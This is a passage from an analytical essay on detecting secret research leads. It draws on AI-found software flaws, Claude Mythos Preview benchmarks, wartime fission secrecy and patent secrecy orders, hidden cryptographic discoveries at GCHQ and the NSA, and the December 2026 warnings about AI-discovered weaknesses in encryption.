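But minor flaws don't explain the whole rise, even for curl. Seven of its nine flaws in 2025 were low-severity, compared with 22 of 36 in the first half of 2026. The number of more serious flaws therefore rose from two in a full year to 14 in under six months, though these are small numbers.

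The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of discovery. Attackers may take months or years to use a flaw after it becomes public, so the 2026 figures are incomplete. An attacker who already has a few reliable ways into a system has little use for hundreds more. When a defender finds a flaw and users install the repair in time, nobody may ever exploit it. A very capable AI that worked only for defenders could therefore hugely increase the number of known flaws while reducing the number exploited.

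The number of exploited flaws is better evidence about harm than about who is ahead in AI research. The number of serious flaws found is a better sign of a lead, especially if they are in old software that experts had already searched thoroughly. An observer would still need to know how much people spent on the search.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to secure their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a differential access programme, meaning that some defenders got the model before others could have it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a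 field that was already improving quickly.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. The difference suggests Anthropic led OpenAI's public model by around four months of progress at the trend's rate, though both estimates are uncertain and OpenAI may have had a better unreleased model.

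Some sceptics had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch traced much of the disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the older benchmarks, so those tests could not separate them.

Epoch had no unsaturated benchmark for finding security flaws, so it used public records. It counted high-severity and critical flaws at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

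This looks like the burst an observer would expect from a lead, but Epoch was cautious about the cause. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so this result only partly supports the idea that spending explains the burst.

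The best natural test is curl, whose maintainers had used several AI scanners before they received a report from Mythos Preview. The model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl's count of flaws was rising about eightfold that year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from other tools and people. Anthropic's lead in finding flaws was apparently much smaller than its lead in exploiting them. Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false positives and better judgment about which flaws mattered, which would still save defenders a lot of time.

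### How repair time delays the count

Public databases also lag behind the discovery of flaws because they date each flaw from its disclosure. Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, a researcher protects users by reporting a flaw privately to the vendor, which repairs it before anyone publishes the details. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they may publish even if the vendor has not finished the repair.

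Suppose vendors normally disclose 300 serious flaws a month, and a new model finds an extra 900 in a single month. If vendors disclosed all the extra flaws that same month, the count would jump to 1,200, four times the baseline. If they repaired and disclosed them at a steady rate over 90 days, the count would rise to about 600 a month and stay there for three months. An observer waiting for the count to triple would miss the burst, even though every flaw eventually became public.

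The delay can also change how a burst of discoveries appears in the counts. Microsoft releases most of its fixes together once a month, which produces regular spikes unrelated to when the flaws were found. If many vendors use the full 90 days, a burst appears almost intact but three months late. A small volunteer project may be able to fix only a few flaws a week, and its count then reflects how much time its maintainers have.

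Project Glasswing complicated matters further because many participants were searching their own products. A vendor that finds its own flaw faces no outside researcher's deadline and may repair the flaw without publishing a separate record. Epoch expected the count to keep rising after May as more of the flaws became public. A company could also delay its reports on purpose, but even if everyone acted in good faith, a 90-day wait would cover most of the four months by which Mythos Preview seems to have led GPT-5.5.

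## American secrecy in the Second World War: missing papers and sealed patents

An observer can look for sudden silences as well as bursts. If researchers who normally publish every month suddenly stop, they may have found something they want to hide. Such a silence takes an indicator well below its baseline and can raise the chance of a lead, whereas the mere absence of a burst leaves the indicator at its baseline and slightly lowers that chance. The best-known example of silence comes from research on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that made the atomic bomb possible.

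### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

Scientists in Germany and Scandinavia discovered in December 1938 that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split other atoms, it would cause a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on private papers and interviews, describes Szilard's campaign to keep the research secret.

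Szilard's colleagues resisted at first. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered him with "Nuts!" In March 1939 Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia and a French team under Frédéric Joliot separately found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers, and two prominent British physicists promised their support. Under Szilard's plan, authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

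Joliot refused, and his team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money for further research. He had also seen an American press report that made him think the main fact was already public. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

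After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most American scientists kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and carbon, which Tate (1940), the editor of the *Physical Review*, had acknowledged on 14 February. That spring, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

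In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

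By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the start of June. Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee released papers it considered harmless and held the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. A sequel to McMillan and Abelson's letter, which reported the discovery of plutonium, reached the journal in early 1941 but did not appear until 1946.

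The government took no part in this. Its own uranium committee was almost inactive, and when Szilard raised the subject of secrecy in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. A foreign observer who noticed the gap in late 1940 and concluded that the United States was building a bomb would have been wrong. American physicists were silent because they were afraid of what fission could do, and a serious weapons programme came later.

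### What Georgy Flerov noticed

The young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had a personal reason to watch the American journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and the *Physical Review* printed their report. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists but then nearly vanished from public view.

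In 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular account, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build an atomic bomb. The army released him in 1943 to work on the project.

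Flerov's inference was correct, but popular versions of the story tend to exaggerate its effect. The Soviet government had already learned from published research that a bomb might be possible. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) proposed using atomic energy for military purposes, based on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. This was more than a year before Flerov inferred from the absence of such papers that someone might be building a bomb.

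Soviet intelligence officers in London had also reported on Britain's plans for a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941, about half a year before Flerov wrote to Stalin. Their reports were far more useful than a gap in a journal, because they described what the British thought they could build and how. Spies later supplied details of the American project too, which no one could have inferred from missing papers.

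Stalin approved a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. An archive's summary of a later letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the programme, attributes the decision to both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports, without separating their effects. The timing doesn't show which mattered more either. The order to resume uranium research came in September 1942, about five months after Flerov's letter and a year after the first reports from London, so neither prompted an immediate decision.

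The letter was probably most useful because it corroborated the spies' reports. The Soviet leadership worried that the British were feeding their spies false information, but Flerov had no access to the reports and reached a similar conclusion from public journals. If the reports had been a deception, American physicists would have had no obvious reason to stop publishing on fission two years earlier.

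### Why the silence was noticeable

Fission research had an unusually clear baseline. In January 1940 Turner published a review of the subject that cited nearly 100 papers from the year since its discovery, or about eight a month worldwide. Suppose that only two a month would normally have come from the United States and that they appeared independently of one another. The chance of seeing none for three months would then be

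P(0) = e^(−2 × 3) ≈ 0.0025,

or about one in 400. An observer could have been fairly sure within a season that something had changed.

The delay depends on how often people usually publish. To reach the same one-in-400 confidence, an observer must wait until about six expected papers have failed to appear. For a company that publishes one paper a year on a subject, that would take six years, far longer than any of the leads in Bostrom's comparison. The fission gap would also have taken longer to detect than this calculation suggests, because Breit's committee let some papers through.

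It also helped Flerov that the field was small enough for him to know who should have been publishing, and that nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. The gap was more suspicious because it was confined to nuclear physics. War gives physicists many reasons to publish less, such as moving to work on radar, but these would tend to reduce the number of papers across the whole journal.

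An AI company's silence would be harder to interpret. AI companies already keep many of their methods private for commercial reasons, so one more unpublished method would hardly stand out. Researchers often publish less after moving from universities to companies, so an author's disappearance from the journals is weak evidence of a secret discovery. A company could also do what Breit's committee did and keep publishing its harmless results. Its output of papers would then drop only slightly, even if it withheld all the important ones.

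AI also creates a problem that Flerov did not face. A capable model could make a discovery in battery chemistry for a company that has never published a paper on batteries, so nobody would notice the company's silence.

Mathematics may be an exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic released results so often in the autumn of 2026. If one of them published nothing for several months while its public models kept improving, outsiders would notice. But the company might have followed the mathematicians' advice to stop testing internal models on advanced problems. Outsiders would have to find out whether it had stopped the research or only stopped publishing it.

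### About 11,200 sealed patents

Before the war, Szilard had patented his early ideas on chain reactions in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. From 1 July 1940, two weeks after McMillan and Abelson's letter appeared, a new law allowed the American patent office to impose secrecy on inventors who had not asked for it. Its secrecy orders forbade applicants to disclose their inventions and suspended their applications.

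*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reconstructs how the programme worked. Examiners forwarded any application that seemed relevant to national defence to a special office, where staff from four government agencies reviewed it. One agency's recommendation was enough to seal the application, but all four had to agree to release it. The applicant could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal. From 1941, anyone who disclosed a sealed invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

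The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications. The proportion was much higher in some fields. Between 1942 and 1944 officials sealed between a quarter and a third of the patents in computing and communications, a category that included radar. In late November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once, leaving fewer than 800 in force, most of them on nuclear energy.

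A foreign observer counting American patents would have struggled to detect the sealing. Total applications fell by nearly half by 1943, as companies moved people and money into war production. If applications had fallen from 100 a week to 50, sealing one in 25 would have removed only two more. The patent office also published nothing until it granted a patent, so the sealed inventions would normally have stayed unpublished for years anyway.

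The end of the programme could have looked like a sudden surge in invention. More than 5,000 of the sealed patents Gross could trace to a grant were granted after the mass release. Someone who counted them as new inventions would have seen a burst of radar and synthetic rubber patents in the late 1940s and wrongly dated discoveries from as early as 1940 to those years. An AI company that released several years of hidden inventions at once could mislead observers in the same way.

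### What the orders did to later invention

To measure the effects of secrecy, Gross identified 8,475 sealed applications, about three-quarters of the total, from government archives. He excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because most of them stayed secret after 1945. He could not simply compare sealed patents with ordinary ones, because officials had picked the more important inventions. The sealed patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as others of the same type and year.

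Gross instead used the fact that the orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay sealed for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compared sealed patents with others in the same technical class, then checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He also followed patents that officials had reviewed but decided not to seal. These showed no such change, which suggests that secrecy, rather than the review, caused the effect.

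Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research agency, sealed patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. Another of Gross's estimates puts their total citations about 65% higher. Long secrecy therefore seems to have reduced the amount of work that built on an invention. Most of the loss was in patents filed three or four years later. The difference then faded, but other inventors had missed several years in which they could have improved on the long-sealed inventions.

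Gross found no such effect for companies with research contracts, or for all the patents together. That makes the result less secure, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Contractors could get permission to share sealed inventions with military suppliers, so their work still reached the people most likely to use it. Gross also tracked new technical words from the titles of the other companies' patents and got a similar result. This helps with another weakness of the study, that American patents did not list citations until 1947.

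The evidence on commercial use comes from one company, Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. Gross searched five editions of its product catalogue for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical edition contained about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from sealed patents, but by 1949 the two groups of terms did not differ significantly. Du Pont may have held back its own products, or other companies may have been unable to license theirs to it.

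Companies that had a large share of their applications sealed were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without research contracts. Patent data can't show whether these companies invented less or only patented less. Gross leans towards the view that they invented less, because large companies, which would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, changed less.

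The programme appears to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross took 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents and counted how often they appeared in other patents and in books. Words from sealed patents became much more common from 1945, just as the secrecy orders ended. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but not sealed showed no such jump in books. This is good evidence about what the public knew, but weak evidence about what foreign governments knew, because they could learn from spies.

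For an AI company with a research lead, the difference between government contractors and other companies matters most. If the government sealed a company's inventions, the company could still earn money from them if the government was its customer. Without a government contract, it would have to pay for the research and then wait for permission to sell the results.

### Secrecy orders today

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system permanent. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the current procedure. If the head of an interested government agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. The office can continue examining the application but will not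 publish it or grant a patent while the order is in force.

Secrecy orders come in three types. The mildest is meant to prevent illegal exports and allows the applicant to file in certain other countries. The second treats the application like any other classified document, and the third covers everything else. An applicant can ask the patent office to change or lift an order, but a defence agency decides. Inventors can't easily avoid the system by filing abroad first, because they need a licence to do so and can lose their American patent rights without one.

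The government publishes the number of orders but not their subjects. The table uses patent office figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. American fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
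| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video by a patent lawyer (Hansen, 2026), gives the latest available figure of 6,543 secrecy orders in force. It also reports 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. The total had risen by only 72 in a year, compared with 316 the year before. Unless agencies lifted far more orders than usual, the surge in new orders did not continue.

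New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, but none was imposed on a private inventor, meaning someone who is neither a government employee nor a contractor. The Navy requested 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. Orders on classified material rose from eight to 94, so the agencies may have changed how they handle applications that were already classified. The figures aren't evidence of a surge in military AI research, though they don't rule one out.

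Even in 2024 secrecy orders were rare. Squires (2026), the head of the patent office, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than a year earlier. That implies about one new order for every 1,300 applications in 2024, compared with one in 25 during the war. Secrecy orders at the present rate would hardly affect a count of American patents, but the government could seal many more, as it did in the 1940s, if it wanted to hide a leader's inventions.

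Compensation is hard to get. An inventor can claim for the damage a secrecy order causes and for the government's use of the invention, first from the agency and then in court. But *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) cites a 1980 congressional report that called this right "more illusory than real". Hansen explains that courts won't award compensation for speculative losses, and an invention that never reached the market has no sales to prove its value. The government can also end some patent suits by claiming that they would expose state secrets, as it did in a case about identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

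There appear to be no publicly known secrecy orders on AI systems or their inventions. That is only weak evidence that none exist, because anyone who receives an order commits a crime by disclosing the invention. The list of technologies that trigger a review is classified. The most recent readable version, from 1971, includes solar generators and inflatable boats, so its scope was already wide then. Nestor notes that the government now counts AI among possible threats to national security, which makes it likely that some AI applications at least get a review.

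A secrecy order also does little if the inventor has already published. American law allows inventors to apply for a patent up to a year after disclosing an invention, and Nestor argues that changes in 2013 weakened the secrecy system by widening this exception. A company that announces a discovery within days, as the AI companies did with many of their mathematical results, leaves the government almost no time to seal it. A company that wants to hide a discovery can choose not to apply for a patent. OpenAI files so few patent applications that even an order on every one would hide very little of its research.

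## Cryptographic discoveries kept secret, from the 1970s to 2026

A government can also hide a discovery by employing the people who make it. Nobody expects them to publish or apply for patents, so outsiders can't detect the secret by noticing that researchers have stopped publishing or by counting secrecy orders. Intelligence agencies have long worked this way in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also kept a cryptographic secret, but outsiders were guessing at its subject within hours of the first official warning.

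### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, argued in an internal report that sharing a secret key was unnecessary. Outsiders later called this idea public-key encryption. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private for decrypting it.

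Ellis had no practical way of doing this. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined GCHQ about two months earlier, found one in November 1973, reportedly in half an hour. In January 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out how two people could agree on a secret key over an open line. Academics in the United States then rediscovered all three ideas.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
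|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a public key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| A practical method, now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 3 years |

GCHQ acknowledged the work only in December 1997, three weeks after Ellis died. The work had officially been secret for 27 years, but for the last 20 the secrecy hid little except that GCHQ had been first.

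The agency seems to have gained very little from its lead. Computers of the early 1970s were slow, and GCHQ already had couriers to deliver its keys. It also had few people who could test the idea. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the approach because he could not prove it secure. Academic cryptographers could not prove it either, but hundreds of them could look for flaws, and their failure to find any gradually gave people confidence in it.

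The commercial rewards went to the researchers who rediscovered what GCHQ had kept secret. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's university patented their method, and in 1996 another company paid about $250 million for the business they had founded. GCHQ could not have sold licences without revealing what it knew.

An observer counting inventions would have missed this lead, because GCHQ released no product and changed nothing that outsiders could see. Only a rumour got out. Whitfield Diffie heard it and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would say little except that the academics had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

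### The cipher that resisted an unpublished attack

A secret way of breaking codes is harder to hide, because the people who know it may want to protect their own side against it. In the 1970s the American government wanted a standard cipher for banks and other civilian users, and it chose an IBM design. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reviewed the design before it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

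By 1974 IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, which extracts information about a cipher's key by comparing how the cipher encrypts pairs of slightly different messages. The NSA knew of it too and asked IBM to say nothing. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publication would have revealed a powerful technique that worked against many ciphers, and that the United States would have lost some of its advantage over other countries.

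The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, 16 years after IBM discovered it. It easily broke several commercial ciphers. To break one Japanese design, an attacker needed the encrypted forms of a few thousand messages of their choosing, while DES would have required about 140 trillion. Biham and Shamir also found that small changes to the tables inside DES, even reordering them, made it much weaker, so its designers had evidently known about the technique.

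Critics had noticed in 1976 that the tables weren't random. The government would not explain how IBM had chosen them, and some critics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness. The pattern was consistent with either sabotage or protection, and they could not tell which without knowing the attack. Outsiders therefore could not use DES as good evidence of secret knowledge until that knowledge was public.

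DES also showed the probable limits of that knowledge. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published a different technique, linear cryptanalysis, which DES resisted less well. Either the NSA didn't know about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it chose not to help IBM defend against it.

Secrecy gave the NSA up to 16 years in which it could use differential cryptanalysis against foreign ciphers, though it has never said how much it did. American banks got a stronger cipher than they could have designed themselves. The secrecy harmed companies elsewhere that sold or bought weak ciphers in good faith, and it damaged the NSA's reputation. The critics had been right about the short key, which the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine that found a key by trial and error in 56 hours.

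### From 30 November to 5 December 2026

Governments were already replacing much of the world's cryptography before AI companies found flaws in it. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break the public-key systems that protect most internet traffic. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics that should withstand such a computer. In June 2026 an executive order gave American agencies until 2035 to finish switching to it, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, confirmed on 27 October that it would disallow the old systems after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

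On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Unreleased Claude models had discovered it. Independent cryptographers found that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post that reconstructs the week, quotes Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

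Around midday in London on Wednesday 2 December, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was advising organisations to keep to their existing timetables. Later that day the NSA told operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. The NSA also issued a calmer statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office. Neither text named a company or an algorithm. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the government's call the same day.

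On Thursday 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that the NSA had not meant Anthropic's published attack, contrary to what many people had assumed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery was new, valid and related to other algorithms "currently in use". The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were behind the warning. Bitcoin fell by more than 10% that day. NIST (2026) posted a short statement at 5.33 p.m. Washington time.

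**Friday 4 December.** Independent experts published competing interpretations of the official texts, and no agency settled the matter.

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or exact discovery dates.

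The missing dates matter as much as the missing methods for measuring an AI research lead. The statement shows a lead over the public, since the models were unreleased and no outsider had published the weaknesses. It also rules out a sole leader in this kind of work, because two companies succeeded separately. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, the dates would put an upper limit on either company's lead on that problem, as they did for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Without the dates, one company could have been three days or three months ahead.

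### What the warnings gave away

The American agencies revealed that more than one AI company had made the discoveries and that these affected cryptography in use. The NSA gave experts more information in its accompanying guidance, where it told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography that it doesn't approve and suggested stopgaps for systems that could not change immediately.

The unapproved methods included the most common elliptic-curve systems, which protect many websites, messaging apps and cryptocurrencies. RSA, the other main kind of public-key system, was among the stopgaps. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) on the day of the warning. He concluded that elliptic-curve systems of the common 256-bit size were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that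 the danger did not depend on quantum computers, because the NSA had mentioned no recent progress in building them.

Others thought he was reading too much into a list. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the NSA had not called the listed methods weak and had never approved them for these networks under its current rules. According to int08h, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped the best-known 256-bit curve, P-256, a decade earlier. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so an algorithm's omission doesn't necessarily mean it is flawed.

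The objection is a good one, because the NSA would probably have listed the same unapproved methods if no AI company had contacted it, so the list alone is weak evidence that one did. Its departures from its usual advice are stronger evidence. The NSA had opposed hybrid systems, which combine an old method with a post-quantum one, but it now told operators how to set them up. Valsorda took this as a sign of urgency, since hybrids were the quickest replacement available.

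Even the timing may have had an ordinary cause. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that a deadline in the NSA's existing rules fell on 1 January, and an agency might well send a reminder a month beforehand. But it would have had no reason to mention secret disclosures by AI companies.

People who had been briefed, or who knew someone who had, gave further hints. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that the government had briefed his company and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, writes that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. On Thursday the security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He warned that cryptographers call a system broken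 when any attack takes less work than the system's claimed security level, even if the attack needs too much computation to use in practice.

By Friday, outsiders had a plausible guess but no confirmation. They could not tell how much weaker the suspected systems were, what an attack would cost or who could carry one out. They also couldn't treat their hints as fully independent, because Schneier's source may have been repeating what Valsorda and others had inferred the day before rather than drawing on inside knowledge.

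### Hurried moves to new standards

Protecting against a secret weakness can reveal it, as eventually happened with DES. Such changes are easier to observe today, because web servers have to reveal to visitors which kinds of encryption they support, and public logs record the certificates that prove websites' identities. If an AI company quietly replaced one kind of cryptography across all its systems, outsiders could notice within days.

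They would then have to compare the change with other upgrades, which were already unusually common, so one more company upgrading early would have looked merely careful. In March, Google had already moved its recommended deadline for the switch forward to 2029, and Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with post-quantum protection at about 70%.

On 3 December, 37 days after publishing its final timetable, NIST announced that a more aggressive one would follow. This was more unusual, because standards agencies rarely abandon a finished plan so quickly. Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named only the broad class of systems vulnerable to quantum computers, which includes both elliptic curves and RSA. The hurry suggested that something serious had happened, but the announcement didn't reveal which system was affected.

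Google's Chrome security team was more specific. According to int08h, it announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027, less than four months later, Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the organisations that issue website certificates. P-256 was also the suspect in Valsorda's analysis. But Google had endorsed the government's call the day before, and it did not say whether it knew about a weakness in P-256 or was following the same public guidance as everyone else.

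The cheapest way for defenders to reduce the danger is to replace the weakest systems first, but an attacker can then work out where to look from the order of replacement. Replacing everything at once reveals less but costs far more. A company that cared mainly about secrecy could instead leave its own systems exposed, as an intelligence agency might if it wanted to keep using the weakness against others.

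Chen's instruction at OpenAI was a different kind of precaution because it restricted research. It became public two days before the official warning, which made it the earliest clue. It was of limited value because it was so broad. The four areas of mathematics Chen named cover RSA, elliptic curves, the new post-quantum standards and a good deal of general computer science. The instruction would also have been sensible if OpenAI had found nothing and was only worried that it might find something.

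### Bitcoin's fall

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so a serious weakness in these signatures could let someone else spend their money. Bitcoin's price fell from nearly $60,000 on Tuesday to a low of $50,926 on Thursday, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Early on Saturday, the price dropped below $41,000, about 31% less than on Tuesday.

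Traders seem to have been reacting to something specific to Bitcoin. Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) notes that share prices were flat and gold rose on Thursday. But Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) cites two other causes reported by CoinDesk, talk of higher interest rates and the movement of coins from some of the oldest Bitcoin accounts. The owners might have moved these coins to sell or protect them, and transaction records don't show which. Lenders also deepened the fall by automatically closing more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money.

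Bitcoin's price would be most useful as an indicator if it fell before the NSA's warning, because that might mean someone with inside knowledge was selling. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) puts Saturday's price at about half its level of 4 November, which implies a starting point of around $82,000. More than half of the loss therefore came before the warning. But AI shares and other risky investments were also falling that month, and the price alone can't show whether sellers had inside knowledge or were just nervous.

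The crash that followed the warning added almost no evidence about the weakness itself, so the two are not separate signs of it. Most traders knew only what the agencies had published, and the NSA's notice would have frightened them whether or not elliptic curves were affected.

The price also reflected how hard Bitcoin is to repair. Nobody runs the network, so its users have to agree on an upgrade. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 price forecast partly because it expected this to be slow. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, quotes an analyst who called the price a prediction market on whether the upgrade would come before quantum computers did. A fall could mean that traders had become more worried about the weakness or less confident in the repair.

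The companies' statement on Saturday calmed traders only briefly. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had ruled out an immediate threat to the public but had not said whether elliptic curves were safe.

### How the agencies' assessments differed

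The official assessments sounded contradictory, even though two of them came from the NSA on the same day.

| Source | Assessment | Advice or plan |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alone, 2 December | "A significant threat", together with quantum computing | Operators of the most sensitive networks should speed up immediately |
| NSA, CISA and White House cyber office, 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Industry and government should upgrade quickly |
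| NCSC, 3 December | New and valid, but no immediate threat | Existing timetable, with the most important systems finished by the end of 2030 |
| NIST, 3 December | Still confident in the post-quantum standards; reviewing the old ones | Speed up aggressively and expect earlier deadlines |
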